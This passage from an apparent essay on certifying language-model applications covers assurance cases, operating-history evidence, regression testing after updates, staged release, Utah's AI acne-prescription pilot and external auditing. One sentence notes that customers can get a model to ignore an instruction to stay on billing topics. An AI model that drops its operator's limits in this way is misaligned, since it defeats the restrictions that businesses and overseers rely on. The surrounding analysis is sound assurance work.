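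Zhao's claim about billing disputes, described earlier, has all five. The record supporting it also includes the versions of the scoring rules and the judge, because a new judge can change the measured failure rate even if the assistant stays the same. A badge that reads only "certified AI" contains no testable claim.

### The argument behind a certificate

Safety engineers usually justify such a claim with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is fit for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three parts: claims about properties of the system or its surroundings, evidence consisting of observations and measurements, and an argument that connects them. Each step of the argument supports one claim with smaller claims or with evidence, up to the top-level claim.

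For the billing assistant, the top claim might rest on six smaller ones, each open to a different doubt.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Where doubt enters |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring rules cover the failures that matter | Expert review, past complaints | Nobody thought of some kind of harm |
| The sampled conversations resemble future ones | Field data on customers' requests | New customers or events change the mix |
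| Reviewers recognize serious failures | Tests on conversations with known failures | The known failures are easier to spot |
| Serious failures occur in under 2.5% of conversations | Failure counts from the sample | Chance, and failures that cluster |
| The assistant can't change accounts | Proof about the permission software | The running software differs from the description |
| The service stays as tested | Design rules and version records | Somebody changes a part without recording it |

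If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the six smaller claims, the confidence that all six hold could be as low as 70%, because the six 5% doubts might not overlap. If the claims are independent, it is about 74%. To be 95% sure overall without assuming independence, the assessor needs more than 99% confidence in each claim. Collecting more conversations reduces only the chance error in the failure count, which is one part of one of the six doubts.

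Bloomfield and Rushby say that assessors of traditional systems also check that the specification meets the requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that anything else in the program does no unacceptable harm. They give the example of a developer who needs only trigonometric functions but installs a whole library. A language model is an extreme case, because a company that wants help with billing also gets a system that can write malware and discuss medicine. Guards can restrict how the assistant uses those abilities, but nobody can list all the abilities and check each one.

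### Operating history as evidence

Safety standards accept field data as part of the case for a component's safety. IEC 61508 calls a component supported by such data "proven in use". The claim requires a documented history of the same item, without significant design changes, in conditions similar to those intended, with failures recorded and investigated.

The amount of operating history required depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 that limits how often a safety function may fail. Process Online's *Proven in prior use* gives 100,000 operating hours for SIL 1, 1 million for SIL 2 and 10 million for SIL 3, all on a given version. Hours from many units count together, so 1,000 devices could reach 10 million hours in about 14 months. The owner must also show that it detected and recorded every dangerous failure.

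Those hours alone don't establish the failure rate. For a function in continuous use, SIL 3 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Ten million hours without a dangerous failure would give only 63% confidence that the rate is that low, which helps explain why the standard also requires other evidence. The automation company Omron lists requirements that operating history cannot replace, including limits on the hardware's architecture, calculations of random hardware failures and rules for what the system does when it detects a fault. If the earlier conditions of use differed in any way from the new ones, the claim also needs further analysis or testing.

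The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, calls the requirements "very demanding" in its guide. At a minimum, the user needs a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures, such as a shutdown valve closing when it shouldn't, from dangerous ones, such as the valve staying open in an emergency. The user also needs a way to judge from the data whether the device suits the application, and keeps overall responsibility for the decision.

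A hosted language model does well on only one of these conditions.

| Condition | Hosted language model |
|---|---|
| Enough operating hours | Easily met by a popular service |
| Unchanged item | The customer may be able to fix the model version, but the provider still controls the servers, filters and routing |
| Similar use | The provider's traffic mixes homework, code and conversation, and may contain few billing disputes |
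| Dangerous failures recorded | The log usually doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from a right one |

If conversations last six minutes, a service with 100 million of them a day accumulates 10 million hours of operation daily. These hours provide less evidence than the same number from separate valves, because the failures cluster. The missing failure records are a bigger obstacle. A plant operator can test whether a valve still closes, but nobody can run an equivalent test on advice given to a customer who never wrote back.

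A company could meet the requirement that the item stay unchanged by running an open-weight model on its own servers and keeping the rest of the system fixed. It could then limit the claim to one use and have experts judge a random sample, which would support a modest figure such as Zhao's 2.5%. It still could not say that it had recorded every dangerous failure. The payment program from the previous section is a much better candidate because bank records show each payment it made.

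### What survives an update

Some updates undermine more of the evidence than others. Zhao distinguishes between changes to the service, changes in how people use it, and changes in how assessors measure it, because each can invalidate a different part of the assessment.

| Change | What needs new evidence | What may carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Failure rates for every kind of request, and the judge's error rates | The usage profile, the scoring rules and proofs that assume nothing about the model |
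| Instructions to the model | The same, since one sentence can affect every reply | The same |
| Retrieved documents | Answers on the affected topics, and a sample of others in case the search results shift | Failure rates on topics whose search results are unchanged |
| Routing | Failure rates on the new servers or model | Results for requests that still go to the old ones |
| Customers | The usage profile, and how hard each kind of request is for the new group | The model's recorded answers to the old group |
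| Judge or scoring rules | All the measured failure rates | Stored conversations, which the new judge can score again |

Changing a system's instructions can affect its performance. Anthropic's request for shorter text in April 2026, for example, lowered one evaluation score by 3%. Version names are also a poor guide to how a system behaves. Zhao cites research by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that found substantial differences in behavior between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

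Even when the weights change, the old version's record still has some value. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) develop a conservative way to use an older system's failure history in assessing its replacement in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Engineers have long made such arguments for mechanical equipment, but Littlewood and colleagues warn that software brings extra difficulties.

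An assistant's record before an update can support a claim about the updated version. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old version fails in at most one conversation in 1,000, and 90% confident that the update made it no worse. The chance that at least one of these judgments is wrong is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the new version also fails in at most one conversation in 1,000.

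Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a much weaker claim, requires 134 new conversations without failure under conservative Bayesian inference and 299 under the simple zero-failure formula. After five such updates with no new testing, though, guaranteed confidence in the old figure falls to 45%. The conservative method then requires 348 conversations, more than the simple formula, so the old record no longer reduces the testing needed.

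An assessor who is certain that an update is an improvement can still become overconfident by taking the seemingly cautious step of using their beliefs about the old version as a starting point for the new one. Suppose they believed there was a 90% chance that the old version fails in 1% of conversations and a 10% chance that it fails in 50%. If they start from those beliefs and the new version completes 20 conversations without failure, they will be almost certain that its failure rate is 1%. But the update may have lowered a 50% failure rate to 5% while leaving a 1% rate unchanged. In that case, there is still a 4.6% chance after the 20 conversations that the new version fails 5% of the time.

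Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case probability that software will handle its future demands without failing. For language models, the hard part is justifying the inputs, such as 90% confidence that an update did no damage.

### Regression tests and staged release

Regression tests, which rerun stored cases on the new version, are one source of that confidence. They work best when the operator compares the two versions case by case. If each version fails on 30 of 2,000 stored conversations, the update may still have fixed 20 failures and caused 20 new ones, which customers who relied on the earlier correct answers would notice.

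Stored cases also become less informative over time, because developers keep adjusting the assistant until it passes them. The pass rate on these cases will therefore rise faster than reliability in use. A random sample of recent traffic avoids this problem, provided the developers haven't already tuned the assistant to that sample.

In a staged release, the operator gives the update to a small share of users, then to more if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the old version has one serious failure in 1,000 conversations and the new version has two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the operator needs about 23,500 correctly judged conversations with each version. A service that sends 1% of a million daily conversations to the update would have enough in two or three days, but judging those conversations would take much longer. The comparison would still miss harms that surface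 weeks later.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar procedure for aircraft, which they call bootstrapping. An aircraft type may need to avoid catastrophic failure for a billion hours over its lifetime, but the few aircraft in service in the first year may fly only 100,000 hours. If, given strong prior assurance, each failure-free hour justifies confidence in ten more, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough to begin. The first year's experience then justifies flying a larger fleet in the second year.

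The tenfold step depends on the prior assurance. With no prior knowledge of the failure rate, an assessor who has seen *n* conversations without failure should expect only about a 9% chance that the next 10*n* will also be failure-free. Bloomfield and Rushby say that systems built on machine learning may not qualify for this kind of inference, because traditional assurance methods don't suit them. A staged release is still worthwhile for a language model because it limits how many people a bad update can reach, but it can't justify rapid expansion the way bootstrapping does for aircraft.

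### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first-time prescriptions for acne. The pilot is a useful case because human oversight loosens as the system's record grows. Patients scan their faces and answer questions about medical history, and the system can choose from only eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The pilot is for adults with mild or moderate acne. It excludes patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems, as Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports.

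For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them all afterwards, at least weekly. After that, physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every case that involves a side effect. (Nolla's chief medical adviser gave KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* a figure of about 500 patients for the middle stage.)

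If physicians find no bad prescriptions, the zero-failure formula gives these 95% upper bounds on the rate of bad prescriptions. They are an illustration, not the state's reasoning.

| Record with no bad prescriptions found | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 100 patients | 3.0% |
| 500 patients | 0.6% |
| 500 patients, if physicians recognize only 80% of bad prescriptions | 0.75% |
| 200 patients since the last update | 1.5% |
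| 10 patients from a group that makes up 2% of the 500 | 26% |

The bounds of 3.0% and 0.6% assume that patients' outcomes are independent, that later patients resemble earlier ones, that the system stays the same and that physicians recognize every bad prescription. Independence is doubtful, because one wrong rule about a cream would affect every patient it applied to. The last row matters if the system reads some kinds of skin less well than others, because an average over all patients could hide the difference.

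We would learn little about the AI from a first stage without injuries, because physicians can stop a harmful prescription before it reaches anyone. The number of prescriptions they reject is more informative, but it may undercount the AI's errors if physicians who see the AI's choice first tend to accept it.

Adnkronos' *Ai, in Utah prescrizioni per l'acne via app senza intervento del medico* quotes the company's conditions for loosening oversight, which include 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Five disagreements in 100 would meet the agreement target, although the upper bound on the disagreement rate would be about 10%. Some disagreements may be harmless choices between two suitable creams, so this is not a bound on harm. The safety condition is also weak statistically. If serious reactions occurred in one patient in 10,000, there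 would be about a 95% chance that none would occur among 500 patients.

An earlier Utah pilot shows how much an agreement rate depends on how agreement is defined. In the pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the prescription renewals that Doctronic's AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. But in 97% of cases, at least one of two reviewing physicians found the renewal appropriate. The system would meet a 95% threshold only under the second definition.

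Suppose that in the last stage Nolla serves 1,000 patients a month, and five of them get a bad prescription that causes no noticeable side effect. Checking a random 10% of patients' cases has a 59% chance of missing all five. Monthly checks would probably reveal a persistent problem of this size within a few months, but not a rarer one.

This schedule is reasonable because the stakes are low. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and some of the medicines are available without a prescription. For a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000 if wrongly prescribed, 500 clean cases would be far too few. Utah says that taking part in the pilot does not mean the state has "approved, endorsed, certified, or vouched for" a product, according to The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*.

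### A certification scheme for language-model applications

*A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a formal certificate could work. A certification authority specifies the property to certify, such as security or readability, and the checks that would support it. An accredited laboratory runs the checks, and the authority signs the certificate if the results are good enough. The checks can cover the model's original training, its adaptation to a task, its replies, and what the application does with them.

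Conventional schemes compare a system's behavior with one expected result. Language models can satisfy a requirement in several ways, so this scheme uses a map of checks with alternative routes. For example, if a model writes a configuration file that runs several copies of a service, the laboratory checks how the file divides traffic among them. If the file uses an automatic load balancer instead, the laboratory checks the load balancer's limits. The certificate includes the map and the results, so a buyer can see what the laboratory examined.

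Bena and colleagues tried the scheme on three parts of an application that checks the security of cloud systems. The results depended heavily on the pass mark.

One part picks the most relevant security checks from a list. When the researchers shuffled the list, an average of 52% of the picks changed for the best of four models and 76% for the worst. An authority could set a maximum for this share, but the scheme also allows a certificate without one. The paper's example is a model whose picks changed 64% of the time. A buyer who saw only the words "resilience to order bias" on such a certificate would wrongly conclude that the order of the list has little effect on the picks.

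Another part writes configuration files. It passed if at least one of ten files had the required security settings. With one style of prompt, the older model CodeLlama passed with exactly one secure file in ten. This could be useful to a developer who generates ten files and can reliably pick the secure one, but a user who runs the first file would face a failure rate of about 90%. With a newer model, Qwen3-Coder, all ten files were secure.

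The third part, which explains results to non-experts, failed. The model had five chances to explain each result in words a final-year high-school student would know, but its vocabulary was too difficult at every level of prompt detail.

The scheme gives a certificate a clear structure and a named issuer, but without the usage profiles and error bars described earlier, it can't bound how often customers will meet a failure. Bena and colleagues acknowledge that its practical use is still limited, partly because the authority has to define all the acceptable behaviors by hand.

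### Whether to certify at all

There is a good case that certification is premature. Bena and colleagues call the assessment of properties such as security and fairness "more an art than a science", and nobody has yet validated Zhao's approach in real use. A certificate could make weak evidence look stronger than it is. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools practicing medicine on their own should meet the same high standards as people, and that he didn't think they could.

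This argument is strongest against certificates for a general assistant, because nobody can write down its usage profile or list its possible harms, and the claim would lack those two essential parts. The argument is weaker for narrow uses. An authority can test whether an assistant answers billing questions from a fixed set of documents and verify the software that prevents it from changing accounts. The Utah pilot is also easier to assess because it covers a short list of medicines and has exclusions. A use is narrow only if its limits are enforced, though, because customers can get a model to disregard an instruction to discuss only billing.

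Continuous monitoring is clearly better than a one-time certificate at detecting drift, and some argue that it should replace the certificate, since any snapshot of a changing service soon goes out of date. But monitoring begins after people are exposed to the system, so it can't justify the first release, and it can only catch failures that somebody or something recognizes. Frequent checks also make errors more likely. If an operator tests for a change every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. The opposite error is as easy to make, because an operator who checks until the first favorable result will eventually approve some bad systems. Zhao therefore says that continuous monitoring needs rules that account for repeated decisions.

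The most defensible arrangement is a narrow certificate that expires, with monitoring data used to decide whether to end it early. Zhao suggests light monitoring between fuller assessments, with a new assessment after a material change rather than after every release. Triggers for a new assessment could include new weights, a new group of customers, a new judge, or a kind of failure that the original argument had ruled out.

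Law can make some of this monitoring compulsory. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and to report serious incidents to the authorities. An ordinary support assistant would usually not count as high-risk. In Utah, Nolla must report adverse events within 24 hours, though it can report only those it knows about.

### Who can check the provider's evidence?

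A factory that claims a valve is proven in use can keep its own maintenance records, but a company that rents a language model sees only its own conversations. The provider holds the records of routing, model changes and other customers' failures, and it has an interest in the result. An outside assessor therefore needs to know which version handled each request, how the provider chose the sample, and what the provider left out.

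Utah's arrangement gives outsiders some access. Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a una IA a recetar medicamentos* (2026) reports that companies in the program must submit monthly figures and that external auditors must review the system's decision records. The monthly figures alone would be weak evidence, since the head of the state's AI office described them to KSL as things like the number of patients served and any outcomes the company has observed. Auditors can learn much more if they choose which decisions to inspect instead of receiving a summary.

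Getting independent oversight also took some pressure. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting to the Doctronic pilot, which they had learned of only after the state agreed to it. The state continued that pilot but removed two drugs from its list. Nolla met the board before receiving its own approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews of its prescriptions and can check the AI's choices against medical judgement. But the value of the 10,000 or more cases that Nolla says it tested before the launch depends on how the company selected and scored them.

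When a provider keeps its training process a trade secret, a laboratory cannot inspect it, so the scheme by Bena and colleagues either leaves that stage out or relies on the provider's documents. Leaving it out is acceptable for a claim about failure rates in use, which a laboratory can test from the outside, but not for a claim that no customer's data entered the training set.

The records may be incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby say that logging can be a critical function, because investigators depend on it after a failure. They cite the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, whose failures were hard to demonstrate conclusively. More recently, according to Infobae, Epic, which makes the medical-records system MyChart, used Anthropic's Mythos model to audit its code and found that some configurations could have let people read patients' records without leaving a trace in the audit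 log. Epic reported no confirmed attack or leak, but an auditor relying on that log could not have ruled one out.
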